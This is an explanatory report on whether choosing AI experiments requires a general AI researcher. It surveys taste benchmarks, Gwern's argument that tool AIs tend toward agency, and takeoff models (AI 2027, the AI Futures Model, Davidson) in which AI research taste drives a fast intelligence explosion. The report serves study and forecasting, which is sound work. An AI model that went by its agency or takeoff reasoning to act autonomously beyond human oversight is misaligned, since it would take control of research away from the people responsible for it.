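# Research taste and experiment selection: do they require a general AI researcher?

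## What research taste is and where it enters AI research

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, choosing and designing experiments, and drawing the right conclusions from results. Scientists in many fields use the phrase loosely, often to describe a senior colleague whose projects tend to work out. It has a more specific meaning in AI research, because AI systems have taken over much of the other work. They write the code for an experiment, run it and fix what breaks, which is called implementation. The remaining work is judging which ideas are worth the computing power. Some researchers argue that only a general AI researcher could do this, meaning an AI system that can do all the cognitive work of a human AI researcher across topics, including choosing what to work on. Others expect something much simpler to be enough, or see no reason for people to stop making these choices themselves.

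Three published definitions of research taste all leave out coding and debugging, but they differ slightly in what they include. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts at planning experiments, includes the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) also includes what a researcher chooses to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its Claude models to develop new ones, includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

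### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a lab is training a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model is weak in Zulu and Basque, costs too much to train, and invents citations. The team must first choose which problem to work on, because it can't take on all of them and no single experiment will settle which matters most. Deciding to start with the languages is problem selection, the part of research taste used to decide which questions are worth working on.

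Next someone needs an idea and a small experiment to test it. The idea might be that the model is learning from the wrong web pages. In an example task of this kind from Jaffe and Sherburn, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a very small model with 33.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The score is the model's average prediction error on clean text it has not seen, with every language counting equally.

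The first experiment in the worked example gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, filters nothing, and leaves every training setting at its default. Zulu has only 12 million tokens in the pool, so the run goes through its pages more than four times. The experiment is meant to provide a baseline rather than a good score, so that when a later run filters out spam, for example, the team can see what the filter did.

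The next step is implementation, in which someone writes the script that assembles the selection, starts the training run and watches for crashes. In *TasteVal*, a separate AI coding agent does all this from a plain-English description, after a monitor checks that the description leaves the agent no research decisions to make. That check is a useful way to tell where implementation begins, which is when no research decisions remain.

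The run returns nine error figures and their average. If the spam filter does slightly better than the baseline, the gain could come from the filter or from luck, since two runs of the same recipe rarely end at exactly the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human experts measured this spread in their first experiment and then dismissed any single-run gain smaller than it. Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's leading models, rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. The experts also tended to change one thing per experiment, while the model bundled several training runs together and so seldom dropped an idea midway. Habits like these belong to experimental taste, the part of research taste used to design experiments and interpret results once the problem has been chosen.

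Finally, the team decides whether to run a larger test or drop the idea. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Its example of work that takes taste is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the stage after the initial learning from raw text. This decision draws on both halves of taste, because the team has to interpret the small result correctly and know what else could use the same computers.

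Epoch AI sorts its tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Build and run are mostly implementation, and taste matters mainly in the other research phases. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), staff classified the output of their own coding agents under the same headings. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

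Counting hours or tokens will tend to understate what research taste contributes. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* and found that high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity.

### Why the choice matters

Researchers can think of far more experiments than they can run. The main limit is experiment compute, the computing power a lab can use to try ideas rather than to train its final models or serve users. Labs spend heavily on it. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, final runs took only a small share of research and development compute at each of the three companies it examined, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Some of the rest is wasted on failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs.

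Compute budgets are also growing fast. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before. Yet OpenAI still calls compute a gating factor and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. This makes sense because if agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, more experiments will be waiting for machines.

Much of what goes through that queue yields nothing. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each AI model 40 hours on a single GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models) per attempt. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved their chosen solution after hour 30. The newer Fable 5.1 reached 43%, so more than half of its attempts still gained nothing from the last quarter of the compute. Late experiments are harder because the easy gains are already gone, so an average idea may fail less often. But a frontier lab works on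 models that thousands of people have already tried to improve, so its experiments are arguably always like the late ones.

Failures matter more because some tests take a lot of computing. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If the model in the nine-language test were a thousand times larger and trained on a thousand times as much text, it would have 33.5 billion parameters and train on 500 billion tokens. That is not an especially big model in 2026, but it would need about a million times as much computing as the small one.

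So labs run small experiments and extrapolate from the results. Each result serves as a proxy score, a measurement that takes less compute and stands in for the outcome they care about. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) traces this practice through scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's error to its size, data and compute, and through DoReMi, a 2023 method that uses a small model to tune the mixture of training data before training the large one. Someone still has to judge which ideas get a small test and whether a gain at 33 million parameters is likely to hold at 33 billion.

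*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much results improve when only the choice of what to run gets better. Its research program worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours of GPU time for each. At every step, the program wrote 15 candidate solutions. When it picked one at random to run fully, its average score was 0.684, on a scale where 0 is the worst result any agent got and 1 is the best published result. The average rose to 0.748 when the program ran all 15 and kept the one that scored best on a validation test, with only that one's running time counted against the 24 hours.

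That gain comes from selection alone, since the same language model wrote the candidates in both cases. But the selection was limited. The program took whichever candidate looked best at the time, regardless of which might lead to better results later. People had also chosen all 20 problems, so the gain doesn't measure the value of choosing a better problem.

### Breadth, capability and agency

Arguments about who or what could make these choices often conflate breadth, capability and agency. Breadth is the range of subjects and tasks a system can handle, and capability is how well it handles them. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions. Foster and colleagues use a similar definition from Wooldridge and Jennings in 1995, in which an agent is a computer system that sits in some environment and acts there autonomously to meet its design objectives.

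Human researchers have breadth, capability and agency together, which is probably why the discussion conflates them. A machine can have some of these without the others. A chess program plays better than any person and chooses its own moves throughout a game, but it can do nothing else. A language model that answers questions about both tax law and enzymes has breadth, but it is not acting as an agent if it only answers questions.

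Models can also get better at a task without the task becoming any broader. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

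Strong agents don't necessarily judge ideas well, either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both near the top of general agentic benchmarks, did little better than chance. The test has only 92 pairs and a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so it can't rank one model against another, but its results are reason enough not to infer taste directly from agentic benchmark scores.

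Four systems show how the properties combine in practice. The simplest is a hyperparameter tuner. Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as how much the model changes with each correction, and the nine-language task leaves ten of them adjustable. A tuner tries a combination, checks the score and tries another. Owen describes this as part of AutoML, an established field that fully automates well-defined steps of machine learning. The tuner is a clear case of a narrow optimizer, a system that searches a given space for whatever scores best on a given measure. It adjusts the settings but does not check whether the Turkish web pages are mostly cookie notices.

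A model that only ranks proposals does a different job. Foster and colleagues built a basic version by giving an ordinary language model a special prompt. It takes the plans and code for the 15 candidates and the scores of earlier attempts, compares the candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament, and returns the winner. It runs no experiments. They also built a version that can run small pilot experiments on its own GPU before choosing. That version has more agency, but its job is still to rank proposals.

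AIRA-dojo, the program that produces those candidates, uses a language model in a search loop. It keeps a tree of solutions and always builds on the one with the best validation score so far. The language model drafts a new solution, or improves or debugs an old one, then the program runs the code, records the score and repeats the process. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes an automated system that follows the same basic pattern on a larger scale. It implements in parallel hundreds of model-written ideas for training language models and feeds the results back. Even at that scale, the work identifies generating effective ideas as the main bottleneck.

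An autonomous research agent decides for itself what to try next. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the percentage they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is another example of the weakness of proxy scores.

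| System | Breadth | Capability | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuner | A handful of settings in one training script | High within those settings | Almost none: every step is another setting of the same dials |
| Model that only ranks proposals | A single kind of judgment, backed by a language model's wide knowledge | Better than a random pick | None, or a little if it can run pilots |
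| Search loop with a language model | Any solution that code can express, for a task and score that people supply; whether this counts as narrow is in dispute | On average short of the best published results | Partial: it acts over many steps, but a fixed rule decides what to build on |
| Autonomous research agent | Hypotheses, experiments and analysis on an open problem | Far ahead of two researchers on one problem | High |

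People disagree about whether a system needs breadth, agency, both or neither to select experiments well, beyond the capability that selecting well implies by definition. If it needs neither, a lab could automate the choice with something like a tuner, or a ranking model that knows one field and never acts. If it needs only breadth, a widely read model that only gives advice would be enough. If it needs only agency, a system that knows one corner of the field and learns by trying things there would be enough. The case for a general AI researcher amounts to the claim that selection needs both.

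The answer could also differ between experimental taste and problem selection. Experimental taste applies within a problem that somebody has already set, while problem selection requires comparing questions that may have little in common. People picked the problem for all four systems in the table before each system started.

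## The case that choosing experiments needs a general researcher

The case for a general AI researcher comes from forecasts, essays and blog posts that each supply part of it. Put together, it has three premises:

1. Once coding is cheap, the choice of experiments limits progress.
2. More experiments cannot make up for worse choices.
3. Good choices cannot come from a system that searches only one space and optimizes only one measure.

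The conclusion is that fast automated progress in AI needs a general AI researcher.

### Premise 1: cheap coding leaves selection as the limit

The clearest statement of this premise comes from AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, divides the work into experiment implementation and experiment selection, which means nearly the same thing as research taste.

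They think that "experiment implementation is easier to automate than experiment selection" because more training data is available for implementation. People have written an enormous amount of code for models to learn from, and developers can generate more practice material because code is easy to grade with tests. No similar test shows whether research contributes much to its field.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then imagine that coding becomes about a hundred times faster. Research speeds up much less, because teams still have to wait for runs, discuss the results and decide what to do next. If implementation takes 80% of a project's time, better coding can make the project at most five times as fast, even if implementation becomes instant.

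Automation has so far come in roughly the order researchers expected. In 2024 all eight of Owen's interviewees predicted that automation over the next five years would focus on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. By June 2026 Anthropic estimated that writing and running an experiment took almost no human time, and its staff had far more new ideas than the company could pursue. Models still lag behind researchers at judging some kinds of ideas. In Baig and colleagues' test, which used pairs of AI safety proposals, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another on an estimated 77%.

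But the lag may not last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work out, at least in some situations. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be as good as the best human researchers at everything else, or very close. The premise doesn't depend on the lag lasting, because selection could still set the pace of research after machines had become good at it.

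A more serious objection is that choosing experiments may not be the next bottleneck. Implementation still needs people. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic found that reviewing code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. Chan and colleagues add two more bottlenecks, training data and the length of training runs, which can take three months or more even if the ideas are better.

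Anthropic also questions how much good judgment contributes. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a fair point about breakthroughs, but someone still has to decide what to scale up and which failures are worth fixing.

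### Premise 2: near-frontier tests cost too much to waste

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that without better selection, "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks". Latency here means the time spent waiting for runs to finish. The hardware problem is worst for tests close to the size of a lab's largest models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count how many of these a lab can afford:

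near-frontier experiments = *x* × (research compute ÷ training compute of the frontier model)

The factor *x* is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. Suppose a lab's research compute equals that of one frontier training run. If the lab can't extrapolate at all, *x* is 1 and it gets one experiment. If it can trust runs a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000 and it gets 1,000 experiments. If the frontier training run grows tenfold while research compute stays the same, the number of experiments falls to a tenth.

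Picking good ideas matters more when a lab can run fewer tests. Suppose one lab picks ideas that work one time in 100 and another picks ideas that work one time in ten. With 1,000 tests, the first lab still finds about ten good ideas, which may be enough. With only ten tests, the first lab has about a 90% chance of finding none, compared with about 35% for the second.

So premise 2 depends heavily on how far labs can trust small tests. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and could get better at it. Knowing which small results to trust is also part of experimental taste, so better taste would let labs run smaller tests and lose less compute on wasted ones.

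Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether labs can replace computing with thinking. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the two are easy to swap, a lab should buy much more computing per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution measures how easy the swap is. A value above 1 means each input can readily replace the other, while 0 means more of one is useless without more of the other.

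Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted raw compute and −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two figures support opposite conclusions, and the second, which favors premise 2, rests on weak data. They took the ratio from a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every lab and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Epoch AI later found that final training runs take only a small share of research and development compute, which also fits poorly with a ratio of one third.

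Better data on whether computing and thinking are substitutes might not support the argument. If they are good substitutes, a lab can make up for weaker judgment by running more experiments, and premise 2 is false. If neither can replace the other, premise 2 is true, but a brilliant AI researcher would soon run out of experiments too. The argument works only if good judgment reduces the number of experiments a lab needs but extra experiments don't make up for bad judgment. Whitfill and Wu counted researchers without measuring how good they were, so their study can't test this.

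*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, describes taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency. If that is right, a lab with half the taste gets half as much from each run, but it can catch up by running twice as many.

On that view, premise 2 is a claim about how much extra compute it takes to make up for worse choices by running more experiments. It takes little when the tests are small and an enormous amount when they are close to the frontier. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the compute would make the program perhaps five times faster. If the same relation held at every scale, doubling the pace would take about 2.7 times the compute, so adding compute would be an inefficient but still useful way to speed up research.

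### Premise 3: one space and one measure leave too much out

In the nine-language task, a hyperparameter tuner can be very good at lowering the average error and still miss three things a good researcher would catch.

Somebody chose that average as the measure to improve, and it may be the wrong one. If people who write in Zulu mostly want help with forms and letters, a lower average error might do little for them. The tuner cannot detect this because the average is its only input.

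Useful ideas may also come from outside the search space. Statisticians who run medical trials often check results as they arrive and stop early once the answer is clear, which can greatly reduce the number of patients needed. The same method can end a hopeless training run on its first day. A search over ten training settings cannot find this method, because no combination of those settings is a new stopping rule.

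Choosing the next experiment also depends on recognizing anomalies. If the error on Basque suddenly halved, a careful researcher would suspect that some test pages had slipped into the training data, whereas a tuner would record its best score yet and build on it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a reason training might not fix this. To teach a model to choose experiments, a developer would need research tasks with known answers, and "it seems really hard to get ground truth for such tasks". Anthropic's experiment with autonomous agents had the same limit, because people wrote the scoring rubric.

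Some evidence points against this case. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that coding also has tasks without clear answers, such as writing code that does what a scientist intended, and their scenario assumes that developers overcome these difficulties. Chan and colleagues list clear measures of success as one reason AI research may be automated before most other work. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on journals' publication decisions in management research. The trained models learned a kind of judgment that eleven leading general models barely showed. Past decisions can evidently serve as a measure of success where no obvious one exists, although a model trained on them also learns the editors' mistakes.

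Premise 3 is therefore stronger for problem selection than for experimental taste. Once somebody has chosen the problem, the measure of success is usually settled too, and the remaining task is mostly to notice when that measure has gone wrong.

### Gwern's argument that choosing is acting

Premise 3 combines breadth with agency. The fullest argument for agency is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed making advanced AI safer by building it as a tool. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent also takes the action.

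Gwern argues that an agent will be better even for someone who only wants good answers. Getting an answer involves choosing which part of the input to study, how long to compute, which examples to train on, what new data to collect and what design to try next. Each choice is an action, and a system that learns to choose well gets more out of the same resources.

The essay also gives a short proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool. An agent can always choose not to act and just answer questions, as a tool does, and it does better wherever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to benefit from exploring.

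A system that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from random examples, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it chooses its own, it can test the middle, discard the half that can't contain the point, and repeat. Ten examples are then enough, because halving the interval ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

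This is also close to the best case for premise 2. Random testing eventually finds the target, but it takes a hundred times as many tests, and the ratio grows as the target gets more precise. Real experiments are noisier and rarely offer a range that each test can cut in half. Gwern cites possible gains of 50% or more for experimental designs that adapt as results come in, compared with designs that split the sample evenly.

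None of this requires breadth. DeepMind's AlphaGo could only play Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict moves from human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern gives a reason to doubt part of premise 3. People let tuners adjust only a few settings because larger searches are hard, but Gwern sees no difference in principle between choosing a learning rate and choosing how many layers a network has. If that is right, the search space can expand to include most of a model's design, though somebody would still have to supply the measure.

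Also, the proof shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests. A tool might still be good enough. And a ranking model that only gives advice is part of a loop that acts if its users run the experiment it ranks first and feed back the result.

### Sourbut's account of taste that wears out

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in AI, gives a different reason why a fixed system might choose experiments badly. Sourbut sees research as exploration, or trying things to find out how they work. How much a lab discovers depends on how many experiments it runs, how informative they are, and how much it learns from each. Taste improves the choice of experiments through rules of thumb for generating, refining and selecting plans. Researchers learn these rules by running experiments or from textbooks and colleagues.

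These rules become less useful over time, because each discovery moves research further from the cases they were learned from. A team might learn that a certain spam filter helps a very small model, then find that a much larger model does better without it. Sourbut compares taste to capital that depreciates, and expects it to depreciate quickly in a field that moves as fast as AI. A model that learned from old experiments and then stopped learning would get worse at choosing new ones, however good it was at first.

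Sourbut sees three ways a machine could choose better experiments than people do. It could learn from many more experiments, learn more from each one, or start with weak taste and reason for much longer. Sourbut expects the returns from reasoning to diminish quickly until new results arrive. Learning from more experiments is a problem for premise 2, because experiments would then improve taste as well as produce results, and a lab that runs many mediocre experiments this year may choose better ones next year.

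Sourbut's account supports the claim that choosing experiments takes agency, or at least a steady supply of fresh results, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that it takes breadth. Most taste does not carry over between fields, though some habits do, such as open-mindedness and planning for surprises. Experts who change fields usually need time before they contribute much. A system that spent all its time experimenting on training data for language models could have excellent taste in that subject without having any in other subjects.

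### How the premises fit together

Premise 1 identifies the scarce input but leaves open who or what could supply it, so it has no bearing on breadth or agency. Premise 2 is mainly about capability, because a lab that can run only a few tests needs better ideas before the first one.

The case for breadth and agency rests on premise 3. Borrowing a stopping rule from medical trials requires breadth, and following up a suspicious result requires agency. Choosing what to measure seems to need breadth more than agency, since a widely read adviser could recommend a better measure and leave the decision to someone else. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a similar possibility, that great engineers and great scientists have the same agency skills and differ only in what they know and understand.

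The conclusion requires all three premises, but the consequence of one failing depends on which one it is. If only premise 1 fails, something other than experiment selection limits the pace of research. If that is the length of training runs, even a superb AI researcher would add little. If it is implementation, better coding agents would be enough for now.

If only premise 2 fails, a lab can make up for poor choices by spending more on experiments. It would still need a way to tell good results from bad ones, and under premise 3 no single measure does that for every problem. Large-scale search could then replace much of experimental taste, but skill at choosing problems would stay as scarce as before.

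If only premise 3 fails, good experiment selection is still scarce and valuable, but a tuner or a specialized ranking model could provide it. Fast automated progress could then come sooner than the argument implies, because developers wouldn't have to build a general AI researcher first.

Besides its three premises, the argument has to assume that people can't go on choosing experiments quickly or well enough, since they already have breadth and agency. Gwern thinks they can't because a slow human step limits the whole process. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, automating everything else can at most double the speed.

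A system could also be broader than one with a single space and a single measure without being able to do all of a researcher's cognitive work. One model could know all of machine learning and recommend experiments, another could write the code, and a third could check the results for anomalies. Sourbut notes that human organizations already divide research this way, and that the parts work more efficiently the better they fit together. This efficiency is a reason to prefer a single general researcher, but it doesn't show that a lab needs one.

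## How takeoff models turn research taste into a multiplier

Several forecasters have tried to quantify the value of better research choices. They need this estimate to model takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from automating the coding in AI research to far outperforming people at every kind of mental work. In the most detailed of these models, as in *TastyBench*, research taste multiplies what a lab gets from its computers.

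Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this by comparing better experiment choices with faster coding. Faster coding can save only the time spent coding, but better choices have no such limit. If an AI picked experiments that were each ten times as valuable, the lab would progress ten times as fast without running them any faster. This is right as long as such experiments exist and somebody can recognize them in advance.

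### Where AI 2027's numbers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 supplement to AI 2027 has an early version of the multiplier, which they have since replaced. They measured AI's help as the number of weeks of unaided progress that equal one week with AI. They counted only software progress, meaning better algorithms and data, and assumed the lab gained no extra computing power.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that a superhuman coder would make AI research progress 5 times faster. This coder is as good as the company's best engineer and 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher. The forecast's estimate for a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the company's best people at the whole research job, is 25 times. The forecast divides that job into implementation and experiment selection. The coder already does the implementation, so most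 of the fivefold difference should come from experiment selection.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 5 by multiplying several guesses. With near-instant coding, a lab could use all its computers on its most important project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one ended. They guessed that this would speed up research 1.5 to 3 times. They multiplied that by 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, by another 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping runs early, and by 1.1 to 1.5 for testing more in each experiment. They then reduced the result by up to a fifth because copies of one AI would share blind spots. This gave 5.8, and they settled on 5.

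A similar calculation gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high. Its two largest new factors were both for taste: 2 to 8 times from having so many more researchers, and 1.5 to 5 times from better ones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a poll that asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current pace, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 40% because frontier labs depend more on compute. Researchers who work 30 times faster have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the 40% figure to that case and got 22% of the full 30-fold speedup, or about 7-fold. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly 8-fold.) They multiplied the 7 by 3 for the larger workforce and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the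 best researcher, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave 26.

The 2.5 is based on answers from eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the authors. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone were as good as the company's best researchers than if everyone were as good as its median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5, because some people at a real company are already as good as its best.

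Another estimate came from a survey of five people from frontier AI companies, who estimated the effect of having 30 copies of everyone working 30 times as fast. Their average answer was about 5. Doubling that to cover software progress alone, then multiplying by the same factor of 2.5 as before, gave 24. The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates use the 2.5 from the same eight people.

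Those eight also estimated that taste alone makes a 3.25-fold difference between a company of top researchers and a company of median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland used that estimate for AI beyond human level. They defined a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. Two more 3.25-fold steps multiply to about 10, which raised the multiplier from 25 to 250.

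None of this explains how better taste gets more out of an experiment. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulation from early 2024 in which Lifland tried to model that. It starts with 10,000 possible experiments, each with random working times and a random gain in algorithmic efficiency. A team with a taste of 1 picks an experiment at random, while a team with a taste of 5 draws five at random and runs the one with the biggest gain relative to the time it takes.

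In that simulation, taste is the number of options a team can compare, and it has steep diminishing returns. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is about 2.5, so ten times the taste adds only about one standard deviation. In the later model, a taste of 5 means five times the value, regardless of how the researcher achieves it.

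### From coding and compute to research effort

In December 2025 the forecasters behind AI 2027 published that later model, the AI Futures Model. It starts with experiment throughput, which is roughly how many experiments a lab can run. Throughput depends on experiment compute, *C*, and on coding labor from people and AI together, *L*:

throughput = [*α* × (*C*^0.65)^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × (*L*^0.5)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

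Here *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much, and a hundred times the coders count as ten times as many. The parameter *ρ* determines how easily compute and coding can replace each other. Its median estimate is −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. This elasticity is between the two that Whitfill and Wu estimated from company data, 2.58 and −0.10.

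Because *ρ* is negative, throughput levels off if only one input grows. In episode 50 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled that unlimited coding would speed up research about 15 times. The forecasters are very unsure of this limit, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times.

The next step brings in taste:

research effort = taste × throughput

Doubling research taste doubles research effort. Doubling effort by adding only compute takes at least 2.9 times as much compute, even with no shortage of coders, because 2.9^0.65 is about 2. The 2.9 figure is close to the 2.7 implied by the Gemini researcher's guess.

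Research effort then improves software efficiency, *S*, which is how much capability the lab gets from each unit of training compute:

rate of increase of *S* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × research effort

The parameter *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it were zero, steady effort would improve software by the same percentage every year. When it is above zero, the percentage shrinks as software improves, unless effort grows. The forecasters estimate *β* by starting the simulation in the 2010s and fitting it to what happened.

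Their earlier forecast of when AI would automate coding assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. Lifland told AXRP that this was wrong, because an AI that could speed up today's research a million times would still achieve very little if software were already close to its theoretical limits. Correcting this mistake and expecting less help from early AI coders moved the forecast about two years later.

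Finally, the model multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, which it uses as a proxy for AI capability. More capable AI supplies more coding labor and better taste, and the cycle repeats.

### Human taste and AI taste

In this model, a researcher's taste multiplier is the progress they get per unit of experiment compute, divided by what the median researcher gets. The forecasters assume that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. They put a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, at 3.7 times the median. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by 3.7^(1/3.09), or about 1.53.

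AI research taste is on the same scale, and every tenfold increase in effective compute raises it by a fixed number of standard deviations, about 1.35 at the median settings. An AI that starts level with the median researcher would need about 200 times as much effective compute to reach the 99.9th percentile.

The AI's taste then keeps improving. At 9 standard deviations above the median, it would be about 45 times the median. Fewer than one person in a quintillion would be that far out, so no human has ever been near it. The forecasters' superintelligent AI researcher would be slightly further up, twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. If the best human is at the 99.9th percentile, that AI is at 9.3 standard deviations, and its taste is 3.7 cubed, or about 50 times the median.

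The model caps taste, so each additional standard deviation adds less as AI approaches the limit. Lifland considers steady exponential growth a good approximation around the human range, so the cap matters mainly for AI well beyond that range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued in 2025 that the ceiling was at least 1,000 times above the best humans, because they saw no sign of taste leveling off among top researchers and no reason to think that people are close to the limits of intelligence. A taste of 50 would be far below that ceiling.

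The model computes a lab's taste as the mean across its human and AI researchers, with AI replacing every human whose taste is worse than its own. This makes the early gains small. If taste at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7, an all-human lab averages about 1.09. When AI matches the median researcher and replaces the weaker half, the average rises only to 1.23. When AI reaches the 99.9th percentile, the average is 3.7, and nearly every further improvement in AI taste raises the lab's average by the same amount.

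### When better taste speeds up its own growth

If there is a very fast takeoff, Lifland expects it to come mainly from better research taste, because a lack of compute soon limits what extra coding can add. A taste-only singularity is a feedback loop in which better taste makes each doubling of AI capability come faster than the last, without any improvement in coding or increase in the lab's compute.

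If software efficiency improves tenfold, taste improves by a factor of 10^*m* and ideas become harder to find by a factor of 10^*β*. The loop speeds up if *m* is greater than *β*, because taste then improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

In Lifland's median case, taste doesn't improve fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of progress. With *m* at 0.248 and *β* at 0.315, a tenfold improvement in software makes taste 1.77 times better and further progress 2.07 times harder. Software has to improve about 16-fold for taste to double, and each doubling of taste takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before.

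Small changes in the estimates would reverse this. *m* would equal *β* if a researcher at the 99.9th percentile were 5.3 times as good as the median instead of 3.7 times, with everything else unchanged. The same would happen if AI could climb from the median to the 99.9th percentile with about 64 times the effective compute instead of 200. The forecasters estimate the gap between human researchers mostly from surveys, including one with only 12 respondents, and the speed of AI's climb from its history in other fields.

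When Lifland's simulations include uncertainty in all the parameters, 38% have a taste-only singularity. In 17%, the loop is at least as strong as in AI 2027, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take less than three years when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and about seven and a half years when each takes 1.2 times as long.

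Takeoff can also be fairly quick without the loop, because labs keep adding compute and coding still helps a little. In the median simulation, AI takes five years to go from automating all coding to superintelligence. Lifland's own median is shorter, at two years, mainly for reasons unrelated to taste. AI could also speed up chip design and production, and labs could shift to research that needs less compute.

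### Davidson's measure of the same feedback

Tom Davidson modeled this kind of feedback in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds, and again with Daniel Eth in 2025 for Forethought, a research group. Davidson's central number, *r*, is how many times the value of AI research labor doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the AI Futures Model, *m* divided by *β* does the same job for taste alone, so the estimates can go on one scale:

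| Estimate | *r*, or *m* ÷ *β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2022 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Davidson, early 2025 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
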